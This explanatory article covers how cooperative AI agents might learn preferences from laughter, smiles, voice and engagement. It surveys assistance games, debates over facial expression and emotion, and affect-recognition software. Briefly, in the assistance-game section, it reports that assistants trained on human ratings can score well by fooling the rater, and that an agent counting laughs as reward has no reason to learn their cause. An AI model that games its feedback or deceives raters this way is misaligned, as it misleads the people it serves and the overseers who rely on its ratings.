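# Laughter, facial expression and engagement as feedback for cooperative AI agents

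## Why an agent would learn from people's reactions

People smile, laugh, frown, sigh and look away when they deal with machines, much as they do with each other. Some researchers use these reactions to teach AI agents (programs or robots that choose their own actions) what the people around them want. They hope the agents can then adapt to a person without constantly asking for instructions or ratings. The main difficulty is that a person's reaction at a given moment can be a poor guide to what they want. The work grew out of affective computing, which the engineer Rosalind Picard defined in 1995 as "computing that relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion". Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*, recalls that colleagues at first thought the idea was crazy, and that she renamed her MIT research group after it anyway.

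Suppose a household robot tells its owner a joke and the owner laughs, which is roughly the situation considered in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, by Weber, Ritschel and colleagues. The robot may have learned that its owner enjoys this kind of joke. But the owner may have laughed out of politeness, or at the robot's flat delivery, or at something on television. Even if the laugh was sincere, the robot can't tell from it whether the owner wants another joke now or would rather it did the dishes. The laugh is evidence about what the owner wants, but how strong that evidence is depends on what else could have caused the laugh.

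An affective signal is an observable sign of emotion or involvement, such as a laugh, a smile, a tone of voice or a shift of gaze. A preference is what a person wants, on reflection, from the agent or the situation. The two can easily differ. Someone can laugh at every joke a robot tells and still want it to tell fewer, or scowl through a physiotherapy session they are glad to have had.

Most of the agents in this field learn by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. In each state, the agent takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which usually makes later rewards count for less. A programmer can define the reward in chess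 as one point for a win, but nobody knows how to define the reward for being good company, so that information has to come from people.

Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on purpose, such as a rating, a vote, a correction or a button press. Implicit feedback is information about preferences that the agent draws from behaviour not meant to instruct it. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of people scowling at robot vacuums and rebuking automatic doors, which they do without intending to teach the machine anything. In the paper's formal version of the problem, the person has a reward function that the agent cannot see. The agent sees only the person's reactions, whose probability depends on that function and on what has just happened, and it has to choose actions that score well on the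 hidden function.

A cruder design would skip the inference and count each laugh as reward, much as Hibbard (2001) proposed to do with human happiness in *Super-intelligent Machines*. Such an agent would have no incentive to learn why anyone laughed.

### The assistance game

A cooperative agent, in the sense used here, tries to advance a person's goal while it is still unsure what the goal is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game, which later authors mostly call the assistance game. The paper builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from someone's behaviour the reward function that would explain it. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning could infer in this way that the person values coffee. The paper identifies two problems with this approach. First, the robot should not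 end up wanting coffee for itself. Second, silently watching someone make coffee efficiently is a bad way to learn the job. The robot would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare beans are, and if it asked what the steam button does.

In the game, a human and a robot act in a shared environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which represents the human's goal. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Because the reward is shared, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, although the rules don't require either.

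Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose that θ is 0.51, a very slight preference for paperclips, and that the robot initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. A human who works as if alone makes two paperclips. The robot then concludes that θ is above one half, 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, for a joint total of about 46.9. The human can instead give up 0.02 of immediate reward by making one of each to signal near-indifference. If the robot interprets the signal that way, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51.

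A laugh can also become partly explicit feedback. An owner who knows that the robot is listening has a reason to laugh a little louder at the jokes worth repeating. A robot that still treats that laugh as spontaneous will misjudge how much weight to give it.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how badly a robot can misjudge a human's goal in a block-building task. The human wants one of two shapes. At a certain point, putting a block at the side is the only efficient move towards the shape the human wants, while for the other shape, a block at the side and a block on top are equally efficient. A robot that assumes the human is acting as if alone will therefore consider the side move at most twice as likely under the true goal as under the false one. If its initial belief in the true goal was b, seeing the move can raise that belief to at most 2b/(1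 + b). When b is below one third, the result stays below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape whatever the human does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, this problem disappears if the robot assumes that people choose their moves partly to inform it.

Until recently, researchers could solve such games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to house-building in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant never sees the plan of the house and has to guess it from what the player builds. With a simulated player, it built about 27% of the house and cut the player's own building actions from about 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help. In one case, the assistant had built the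 walls too high, so the player removed one of the extra blocks and the assistant removed the rest.

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to training on human ratings, where an assistant can score well by fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the score depends on the person's actual goal, so fooling the person doesn't raise it. But the method needs an accurate model of how people behave given what they want, which in Minecraft means predicting where players put blocks. An agent that learns from affective signals needs a similar assumption, called an observation model, about how likely each reaction is given what the person wants. This model is much harder to get right for laughter than for block placement.

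There is some precedent for widening the range of evidence an agent learns from. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses one formalism to treat demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot aside and even switching it off as choices that make sense given what the person wants. Laughter fits less neatly because people do not usually choose to laugh.

### Preferences in cooperative AI

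An agent that misreads preferences can spoil an outcome that both sides would have liked. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes this the starting point of a research agenda on how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. It names four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The first, understanding, includes knowing what the other party prefers.

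In one example, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either, as long as they work on the same one. If both pick C, each gets a payoff of 1. If Row picks D and Column picks C, Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. Their interests don't conflict, and if Row knows what Column prefers, Row will pick C. But working on C alone would give Row a payoff of -0.1, so if Row doesn't know, D has the higher expected payoff unless Row thinks Column is at least 52% likely to choose C. Both can therefore end up with less only because Row doesn't know Column's preference.

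Dafoe and colleagues give several reasons why preferences are hard to learn. People probably cannot completely state their preferences about broad matters, may not have adequate conscious access to them, and have an incentive to misrepresent them where interests conflict. The first two difficulties are reasons to look at affective signals, since a reaction might carry information that the person could not have put into words. The third is a reason to treat those signals with caution, because people can also fake a smile.

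A robot and its owner are a marginal case for this agenda. Dafoe and colleagues care most about bargaining and trust between several parties with separate interests, and they largely leave getting one machine to do what its owner intends to the field of AI alignment. But they discuss assistance games, and they expect preference learning to matter for writing aids and personal assistants. They also note that agents often learn more about each other by sharing information explicitly than by observation.

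### Few people give ratings

Asking people for feedback is of limited use, mainly because they seldom answer. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of chatbot users who give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at 1 to 3%. That figure is rough, since it comes from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which took it from a software vendor's 2024 blog post. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer evidence from Meta's own traffic, where about 0.1% of the company's chatbot messages receive a "love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. The two figures are not comparable, because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of messages, but either way a developer who waits for ratings will get no feedback on most of what the system does.

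The few people who do respond are also unrepresentative. They tend to hold extreme opinions, according to Wang and colleagues. Han and colleagues found that the hearts cluster in a few kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI and personal writing, and that people often use them to say goodbye. Asking more often is not much of a remedy, since frequent requests for feedback could lower satisfaction, according to earlier work cited by Chang and colleagues.

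By contrast, people react without being asked, so learning from their reactions puts no extra burden on them, as Cui and colleagues stress. They expect a minute of this implicit feedback to be less informative than a minute of deliberate teaching, and harder to interpret. Reactions can also be sparse in text. When a language model labelled 88,920 real ChatGPT conversations for the dataset that Wang and colleagues used, it marked about 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction, which leaves more than four in five with neither. A camera or microphone might pick up reactions that text misses.

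Chang and colleagues found some evidence that an agent can learn what people prefer from behaviour it doesn't have to ask for. They recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowd workers, and tracked their gaze by webcam, while the workers read chatbot answers. In about half the tasks, the workers compared two answers side by side. Models that had only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model that also had the gaze and mouse data reached 64%. The gain was real but modest, and most of it came from the mouse data. Chang and colleagues expect future assistants to use facial expressions and gestures as well, which their experiment did not cover. They also worry that companies will track people's eyes and hands without consent.

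### From a want to an update

Several steps link the owner's preference to any change in the robot's behaviour. The owner wants something, such as a bit of lightness after a long day. The joke satisfies that want or doesn't, and the owner feels something as a result. The owner's face or voice may then express that feeling. A microphone picks up the sound and software labels it as laughter, a step called affect recognition. The robot infers from the label what its owner probably wants, then updates its policy to tell more or fewer jokes of that kind.

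Any of these can fail while the others work perfectly well:

- The want may be unsettled, or gone by the next morning.
- The feeling may run against the want, as when a reminder irritates the very person who asked for it.
- The expression may not match the feeling, since amused people keep a straight face in meetings and bored guests smile at their hosts.
- The detector may take a cough for a laugh.
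- The inference may credit the wrong cause. Cui and colleagues note that people react late, or in anticipation, or to something else in the room, and that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.
- The update may overshoot, so that a robot which has rightly concluded that its owner likes puns goes on to tell forty a day.

Small errors add up across the five links between what a person wants and the agent's update. If each link held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time. Improving one link also does little for the rest. A better laughter detector will mistake fewer coughs for laughs, but it will still detect polite laughs as reliably as real ones.

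## What smiles, laughs and frowns reveal about the person

Psychologists broadly agree that people smile more often when they are happy than when they are not. But ever since Charles Darwin published a book on emotional expression in 1872, they have disagreed about how strong the link is and why it exists. If a smile is an involuntary by-product of amusement, a robot that has just told a joke can treat its owner's smile as a rough measure of amusement, whereas if people smile mainly to get on with each other, the owner may be smiling more out of politeness.

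### From feeling to face

An expression usually begins with an appraisal, a person's evaluation of what an event means for them. Nikolic, Kret and colleagues (2026), in *How and Why Emotions are Expressed*, describe the next stage with a scheme from the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs. Signals from the senses and the situation feed into a single emotional state, which produces many responses, including changes in heart rate, voice and face. The person's goals and the social rules of the situation also affect what the person expresses, partly through control by the prefrontal cortex. Nikolic and colleagues cite a survey of 49 neuroscience papers in which Lee and colleagues concluded that feeling and expression are at least partly separable.

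Appraisal theorists think that individual facial movements can come directly from particular appraisals. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, contrast this with the more common assumption that each emotion triggers a ready-made whole-face expression. On the appraisal account, a furrowed brow might only reflect a judgement that there is an obstacle, which would fit with people frowning over crosswords as well as insults.

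*A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude among the emotions that have no distinctive facial expression, while pride and shame show in the body rather than the face. According to the paper, whether an emotion evolved an expression depends on whether our ancestors gained or lost by letting others see it. A parent who looked frightened of a dangerous animal, for example, could warn a child. The lack of an expression for regret especially limits an agent that learns from faces, since regret is often about a choice the person would now make differently.

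### Theories of what expressions are for

The psychologist Paul Ekman's basic emotion theory holds that each of a small set of emotions, usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, has a facial expression that people everywhere make and recognise. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts the best-known experiment behind this idea, in which Ekman asked people from a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look in various situations, such as the death of their child. Americans identified the emotions with high accuracy, and the New Guineans did reliably well with faces that Americans had posed. Because all the faces were posed, the experiment is good evidence that the two groups shared ideas about what emotions look like, but weaker evidence about what people's faces do when they feel something.

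Ekman's theory allows for variation. The typical angry face has furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips, but on a given occasion one of these may be missing or the mouth may also widen. Basic emotion theorists attribute bigger departures, such as smiling in anger, to deliberate suppression or to display rules, which are learned norms about which feelings to show and to whom. Many researchers accept the theory's premise that discrete emotions exist. *What Scientists Who Study Emotion Agree About* reports a survey in which 74% of emotion scientists endorsed discrete emotions, alone or alongside broader dimensions such as positive and negative. Of these, 91% considered anger empirically established and 76% happiness. These figures don't measure how reliably people show the emotions.

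Ekman and Wallace Friesen also published the field's main measuring tool, the Facial Action Coding System, in 1978. It breaks facial movements into numbered action units, each produced by a muscle or group of muscles. Action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and action unit 6 raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Together they make a Duchenne smile, which many researchers have taken as the mark of genuine happiness.

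The most thorough critique is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues. They treat reading a face as a problem of conditional probability, such as how likely a scowling person is to be angry. A scowl is a good guide to anger only if it is reliable, meaning that angry people usually scowl, and specific, meaning that people rarely scowl for other reasons. The link also has to hold across situations and cultures. They conclude that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. They say that some of their own earlier experiments also took the link for granted.

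In a statement from the Waisman Center (2019), Barrett estimates that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. An article in Scientific American gives about 35%, including partial scowls. People also scowl when they are concentrating, which weakens the inference from scowling to anger even more. Suppose someone is angry for 5% of the time they spend with a robot, scowls for a quarter of the time they are angry, and scowls in concentration for 5% of the rest. Only about a fifth of their scowling would then happen while they were angry.

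Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli reject the idea that faces give readings of emotion, even noisy ones. On their behavioural ecology view, people use their faces to influence each other. A smile may invite someone closer and a scowl may warn them off, whatever the person feels at the time. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) gives the example of a friend who scowls when someone asks about the weather. The scowl could mean that the weather is bad, or so obviously bad that the question is silly. The friend could also be thinking about something more important, or still be upset about yesterday's argument. An observer needs to know the situation to tell which explanation is right.

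On this view, expressions may still be useful to a cooperative agent. If a person scowls at a robot to make it stop, the scowl is close to a request, and the robot may not need to know whether the person is angry. But it would have to work out whom the scowl was meant for, and to expect polite smiles and perhaps tactical ones.

### How often the predicted face appears

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies that had measured both people's facial expressions and their experience of the six classic emotions. On average, the emotions co-occurred with their complete predicted expressions, scored with the Facial Action Coding System, at a rate of 0.13, or roughly one emotional episode in eight. Including partial expressions raised the rate to 0.23. The average correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and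 the intensity of the predicted expression was 0.30. Both co-occurrence and correlation were highest for disgust and lowest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It calculates that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported across personality and social psychology. Durán and Fernández-Dols left out studies that compared the same person at different moments, and kept studies of amusement out of their main analysis of happiness. The reply also argues that including both would have made the association look stronger.

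The two sides disagree mainly about the standard to apply. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a psychological theory, but it helps little in reading one person's face. If people were happy half the time and smiled half the time, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that guessing happiness from smiles was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An agent could still learn something from many such guesses, provided that the errors were not all in the same direction.

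The true link may also be stronger than these figures, because nobody has a dependable measure of emotion to compare faces with. Barrett and colleagues explain that bodily measures can't reliably identify an emotion. In anger, for example, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore mostly rely on what people report feeling, or on the assumption that a given film clip makes people sad. Errors in those measures tend to lower the correlation, even if the face is a good guide to emotion.

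A study of tennis players gives some support to the objection about comparing the same person at different moments. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* compares how strongly players felt emotion with how strongly they showed it from one point to the next. Within the same player, the two correlated at 0.58 for positive emotion after won points and 0.64 for negative emotion after lost points. Competitive tennis probably brings out stronger feelings than most laboratory film clips, and players have little reason to look composed. But comparing each player only with themselves also removes differences in how expressive people are in general, which suggests that an agent could do better by learning how one person's face shows emotion than by applying an average rule to everyone.

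Research across cultures has found more regularity than the critics' figures might suggest. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Alan Cowen and colleagues used neural networks to label 16 types of facial expression and their contexts in 6 million videos from 144 countries. The associations between expressions and contexts were about 70% preserved across 12 world regions. But the people in the videos had not reported their feelings, so the result links expressions to contexts, such as weddings, rather than to emotions.

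*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyzes 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos. The reactions came mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan, who also reported what they felt. Their facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of their experience. Basic emotion theorists can fairly say that research limited to six emotions and their textbook poses misses much of this information. But people also differed enormously in how they experienced the same video.

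Even skilled performers do not use one face per emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analyses photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. Yet surprise had the weakest link between emotion and expression in the analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols. This may mean actors and audiences share a clear idea of a surprised face that people seldom make when they are surprised.

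### Smiles of frustration

Acted expressions can be even more misleading about frustration. In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) first asked 15 employees of a large company to describe a frustrating experience to an on-screen character and to let their frustration show. Nearly 90% of them did not smile.

The researchers then caused real frustration in 27 MIT graduate students, who thought they were evaluating the usability of a web form. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, and the instructions falsely stated that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. The form rejected the date they entered for being in the wrong format, though it had not explained which format to use. Then it rejected their "About Me" text for being under 500 characters, and the researchers had disabled copying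 and pasting. Next, the form showed them nearly illegible CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, and rejected every answer. Finally, it asked the students to look into the camera and explain why they had been slower than most people.

Close to 90% of the students smiled during this experience, although they reported being frustrated. They then watched a video of a baby laughing and told a funny story from their own lives on camera, except for two who said they were still too frustrated to share one.

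Hoque and colleagues also collected 34 smiles from the recordings of students filling in the form or watching the baby. They showed these clips, without sound, to ten people who didn't know the purpose of the experiment. The viewers correctly identified 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones. Software that tracked how each smile changed over time classified 92% correctly. That figure is uncertain because there were so few clips, and Hoque and colleagues note that their testing method can give optimistic results. The delighted smiles lasted almost 14 seconds on average and the frustrated ones about 7.5. In some students, delight built up gradually, while others began their complaint about the form with a broad smile and then hardly smiled again. One student smiled much the same way in both situations.

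The experiment can't establish why students smiled at a broken form. They were alone in the room, but they may have been polite because the researchers were MIT colleagues who would watch the recording. They may also have smiled to cope, or to show an imagined listener that they were putting up with a lot. The 90% figure comes from moments when students were speaking to the camera, which makes politeness more relevant than it would be in silent use of a website. But students also smiled in frustration while filling in the form, so speaking to the camera can't explain all of the smiles. The sample was also narrow: all 27 students were graduate students at one university, and 22 were men.

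### Alone and watched

Even minimal company changes how much people smile. Hoque and colleagues describe an experiment by Fridlund in which people watching a pleasant video smiled as much when they believed their friends were watching it in another room as when they watched with friends. They also cite an earlier study in which preschool children produced more Duchenne smiles when they failed at a task than when they succeeded.

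Adults who have just won something do not always smile either. Barrett and colleagues report two field studies of winning judo fighters, in which only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners produced a Duchenne smile. All eight smiles in the first study happened during a social interaction. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighter's self-reported happiness did.

But people also make facial expressions in private. Namba, Kabir and colleagues (2017), in *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, reanalysed secret recordings of Japanese participants watching film clips meant to evoke surprise, amusement, disgust or sadness. They found that particular facial movements corresponded to what the participants reported feeling, as Ekman's theory predicts. Fridlund can reply that even solitary viewers have an audience in mind, but this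 makes his view hard to test, because it is difficult to be sure that someone isn't imagining an audience.

Display rules also vary between cultures. In the experiment with 45,231 reactions, many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the Western countries while reflecting similar experiences. A faint smile in Tokyo may therefore reflect as much enjoyment as a broad one in Toronto. An agent that judges enjoyment by how broad the smile is would then underestimate how much the person in Tokyo is enjoying themselves.

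It is unclear whether an owner at home with a robot regards it as company. Hoque and colleagues cite earlier research in which people treated computers much as they treat other people. If owners do the same with robots, they may smile at a bad joke partly to be polite to the robot.

### Laughter

Most laughter has little to do with jokes, so a laugh doesn't reliably show amusement, even though it is harder to fake than a smile. In the early 1990s, the neuroscientist Robert Provine and his assistants eavesdropped on conversations in public places and recorded 1,200 episodes of laughter. They judged that only 10 to 20% of the remarks before a laugh were even remotely humorous. Most were ordinary, such as greetings and goodbyes. Speakers laughed 46% more often than listeners. In an earlier study by Provine, students who logged their behaviour laughed about 30 times as often in company as alone.

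These figures are a problem for an agent that treats laughter as approval. People who laugh while talking to a voice assistant may be laughing along with their own words, as they do with friends, rather than at the assistant's last answer.

Researchers often divide laughter into spontaneous and deliberate kinds, but *'Should we laugh?'* documents that they use different labels for the two, such as authentic and fake, mirthful and polite, or involuntary and voluntary, and often define them differently. In one study it describes, listeners sorted 254 laughs from conversations during online video games. They were told to call a laugh social if the person laughed to keep the exchange going, as in polite, embarrassed or cynical laughter, and spontaneous if the person was reacting to something outside the conversation, such as a funny clip. These definitions confuse why people laugh with whether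 they can control it, since a nervous laugh can be involuntary and still smooth over an awkward moment.

Before their main experiment, Hoque and colleagues asked people to look into a camera and speak. Many felt awkward doing this for the first time, and some laughed, so the researchers added a second question and used only its answer as a sample of a neutral expression. People may laugh from the same awkwardness when a robot first arrives in their home, even if it has done nothing funny.

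Mocking laughter causes a different problem because it can be sincere. Someone who laughs when a robot drives into a table leg may be amused, but presumably still wants the robot to learn to avoid obstacles.

Listeners can tell spontaneous laughter from deliberate laughter, but not very well. In *Laughter and culture*, Gregory Bryant and colleagues played 36 laughs, half of them spontaneous, to 884 listeners around the world. Average accuracy ranged from 56% to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Listeners were more likely to call a laugh real if it was higher in pitch and varied more in loudness. People from small-scale societies were slightly more likely to call laughs fake, so they were better at identifying deliberate laughs and worse at identifying spontaneous ones. The recordings were short and left out the surrounding conversation, so people who know each other and can see what happened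 probably do better.

Kamiloğlu, Tanaka and colleagues (2022), in *Perception of group membership from spontaneous and volitional laughter*, found that Dutch and Japanese listeners could tell from a laugh whether the person laughing belonged to their own cultural group, and did equally well with spontaneous and deliberate laughter. *Laughter and culture* suggests that spontaneous laughter is more common between friends and deliberate laughter between strangers. The same laugh may therefore deserve different weight depending on how well the people know each other.

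### People whose faces show less

Some people's faces show little of what they feel. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face and reduce spontaneous smiling without reducing enjoyment. Facial palsy can stop one or both sides of the face from moving. Autistic people vary widely, and some express feelings in ways that others misread. *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous* notes that atypical expression can accompany social difficulties in all three conditions. A robot that mistook a still face for boredom would repeat a mistake that other people already make with many of them.

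The voice can have the same problem. Nikolic and colleagues describe patients with damage to part of the right frontal lobe who have trouble putting emotion into their voices but can still understand it in other people's. An agent that switched from the camera to the microphone would therefore help only some people. Asking people how they feel doesn't always work either, because those with alexithymia have difficulty putting their feelings into words and may be unable to report an emotion they are having.

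Simple rules can also mislead people who are learning to read facial expressions. Hoque and colleagues consider an autistic person whose therapist has taught them that raised cheeks and lip corners mean delight. This person would label all eight smiling faces in the paper as delighted, although four of the people shown were frustrated. The rule would mislead other people too, since all 12 people whom the researchers asked to label the same images scored at or below chance.

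### Enjoying something and wanting it

A sincere laugh does not always mean that the person wants another joke, since people can enjoy something without wanting more of it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that liking and wanting depend on partly separate systems in the brain. Much of his evidence comes from the faces of rats, which lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. He uses these reactions to measure how much they like a taste.

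In one series of experiments, he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without artificial feeding. But they still licked their lips when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, so they appeared to like it as much as before. In other experiments, electrical stimulation of another brain region made rats eat eagerly without increasing their signs of enjoyment. In both cases, someone watching only the rats' faces would have misjudged how motivated they were to eat.

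Berridge uses "wanting" to mean an urge, often set off by a cue such as the sight or smell of food. This is different from what a person wants on reflection. A smoker may crave the next cigarette, get little pleasure from it and wish they had quit years ago. An agent that satisfied the craving would fail the smoker. If the smoker did enjoy the cigarette, an agent that looked only for signs of pleasure would fail them too.

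The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew a related distinction between experienced utility, which is how good or bad something feels while it is happening, and decision utility, which is the weight people give to an outcome when they choose. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues asked people to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The longer trial involved more discomfort, but when asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 people chose the longer one, apparently because they remembered it as ending better.

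An agent that added up grimaces during the two trials would have recommended the shorter one, but most participants chose the longer one. An agent that copied their choice would have given them unnecessary discomfort. If someone had explained that the longer trial was the shorter one plus another half minute of cold water, some might well have changed their minds.

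## Recognising emotion from the face and the voice

Affect recognition software turns a video frame or a few seconds of speech into a label or number that an agent can use. It works well on actors performing a fixed sentence in a quiet studio, but much worse on everyday behaviour. It is trained mostly on observers' judgements of emotion, so even perfect software would reproduce an observer's impression, which may differ from what the person felt.

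### From a video frame to an emotion

OpenFace, a free toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University, performs most of the usual steps. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes its third version. A detector first finds the face in the frame, draws a box around it and straightens it. A second network then locates landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. For each landmark, it estimates the probability of every position and takes the average position, weighted by probability. On a standard test with 68 landmarks, the average error is about 2.9% of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes, compared with 5.2% for the previous version.

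A program can also use landmarks to estimate head pose, meaning how far the head turns, nods or tilts. A common method is to rotate a standard three-dimensional head until its points line up with the landmarks. OpenFace 3.0 doesn't list head pose among its outputs, but it estimates the direction of each eye's gaze. Its gaze error is about 2.6 degrees for people using laptops and 10.6 degrees on a harder collection with gaze in every direction.

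A turned head hides part of the face, which makes the later steps harder. Hu and colleagues found that one specialised emotion classifier was right for 62.7% of faces within 15 degrees of the camera, but only 57.4% of those turned more than 45 degrees away. OpenFace 3.0 stayed between 58% and 60% across the range of angles. Hu and colleagues think it benefited from learning gaze estimation at the same time as emotion recognition, since the gaze data contain many turned heads.

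The toolkit scores action units, the coded muscle movements, by combining the landmarks with a second numerical description of the face from a network originally built to recognise people. It represents each action unit as a set of numbers, links units whose numbers are similar in that particular face, and adjusts each unit based on the ones linked to it. Strong evidence of raised cheeks can therefore affect the score for raised lip corners.

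A separate layer takes the same combined description and picks one of eight labels: neutral, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust, anger or contempt. This layer does not use the action unit scores, so the software can label a face angry without detecting a lowered brow. One version of OpenFace 3.0 chose the right label for 60% of the test photographs in a large collection called AffectNet. The best specialised system got 65%, and random guessing would get 12.5%. Processing a frame takes about 38 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, fast enough for a robot to follow a face in real time.

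Instead of choosing a label, other programs estimate two numbers, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotional state is) and arousal (how calm or activated the person is). This suits an agent that only needs to know whether things are going well or badly, and it avoids forcing a mild or mixed expression into one of eight categories.

An agent can also detect only the action units and leave the interpretation to a language model. Feng, Fleig and colleagues did this with an AI tutor in *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026). If the software scored the lip-corner movement at 1.7, for example, the tutor received the words "moderately smiles" along with the conversation so far. Human raters found that the tutor responded better to the student's expression when it had these descriptions. But the students were simulated, using videos of people imitating expressions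 on request, and the researchers chose the thresholds partly by trying the software on themselves. The experiment shows that a language model can use action units, but not that it understands what a real student's face means.

### From a recording to an emotion

Software for recognising emotion in speech traditionally used features that engineers had chosen by hand, mainly pitch, energy (roughly, loudness) and spectral features, which describe how the sound's energy divides between low and high frequencies. A classifier then learned which combinations went with which emotions. Excited and angry voices are both often high, loud and fast, so these features reveal more about arousal than about valence. The words are usually a better guide to valence.

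Most recent systems start from a self-supervised speech model, such as WavLM or HuBERT. The model learns to predict masked stretches in large amounts of recorded speech. This training requires no emotion labels, yet the model's internal numbers end up carrying information about tone and rhythm as well as words. Researchers can then train an emotion classifier on top of the model with a much smaller set of labelled clips.

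*MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a speech emotion contest, which combined several such models. The team extracted features from the sound with WavLM, HuBERT and the speech recognition model Whisper. Whisper also transcribed the words for a text model to process. The team trained 14 classifiers on different combinations of these inputs, then a final layer that learned how much weight to give each classifier for each emotion.

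They also kept the labellers' disagreements in the training data. If two listeners heard happiness in a clip and one heard no particular emotion, the classifier learned to give happiness two thirds of the probability and neutral one third. In the four classifiers they examined more closely, training on a single "correct" label instead lowered the score by an average of 8%.

Multimodal language models can judge emotion without a separate classifier, by taking a recording or video with a question in ordinary language, such as "Does this person sound frustrated?", and generating an answer. An agent's developers therefore don't have to decide in advance which emotions matter, but the results depend on how the question is worded. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested five prompts with Qwen2-Audio, an open model, on 35 collections of emotional speech. On 11 of them, the best and worst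 prompts differed by more than 20 points out of 100. Asking the model to transcribe the words first usually lowered scores on acted speech, where actors often say the same sentence in every emotion, and usually raised them on natural speech.

### What the scores measure and hide

Accuracy, the share of cases the software gets right, can hide a complete failure to recognise rare emotions. Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues (2026), in *From Affect to Complex Behavior*, describe a contest in which experts labelled about 1.5 million video frames with eight kinds of expression. The experts labelled 34% of the frames "other" and just over 1% "fear". A program that always answered "other" would be 34% accurate on these frames without recognising anything.

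Balanced recall fixes this problem. Recall is the share of the true cases of an emotion that the software finds. Balanced recall is the average of this share over all the emotions, so fear counts as much as "other". The program that always answers "other" would score only 12.5%. However, balanced recall doesn't show how many of a detector's alarms are false. Suppose a robot's owner is angry 2% of the time, and a detector catches 80% of the angry moments but also mistakes 10% of the rest for anger. Its balanced recall is 85%, but only about one in seven of its alarms is right.

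The F1 score takes false alarms into account. It combines recall, R, with precision, P, which is the share of alarms that are right:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

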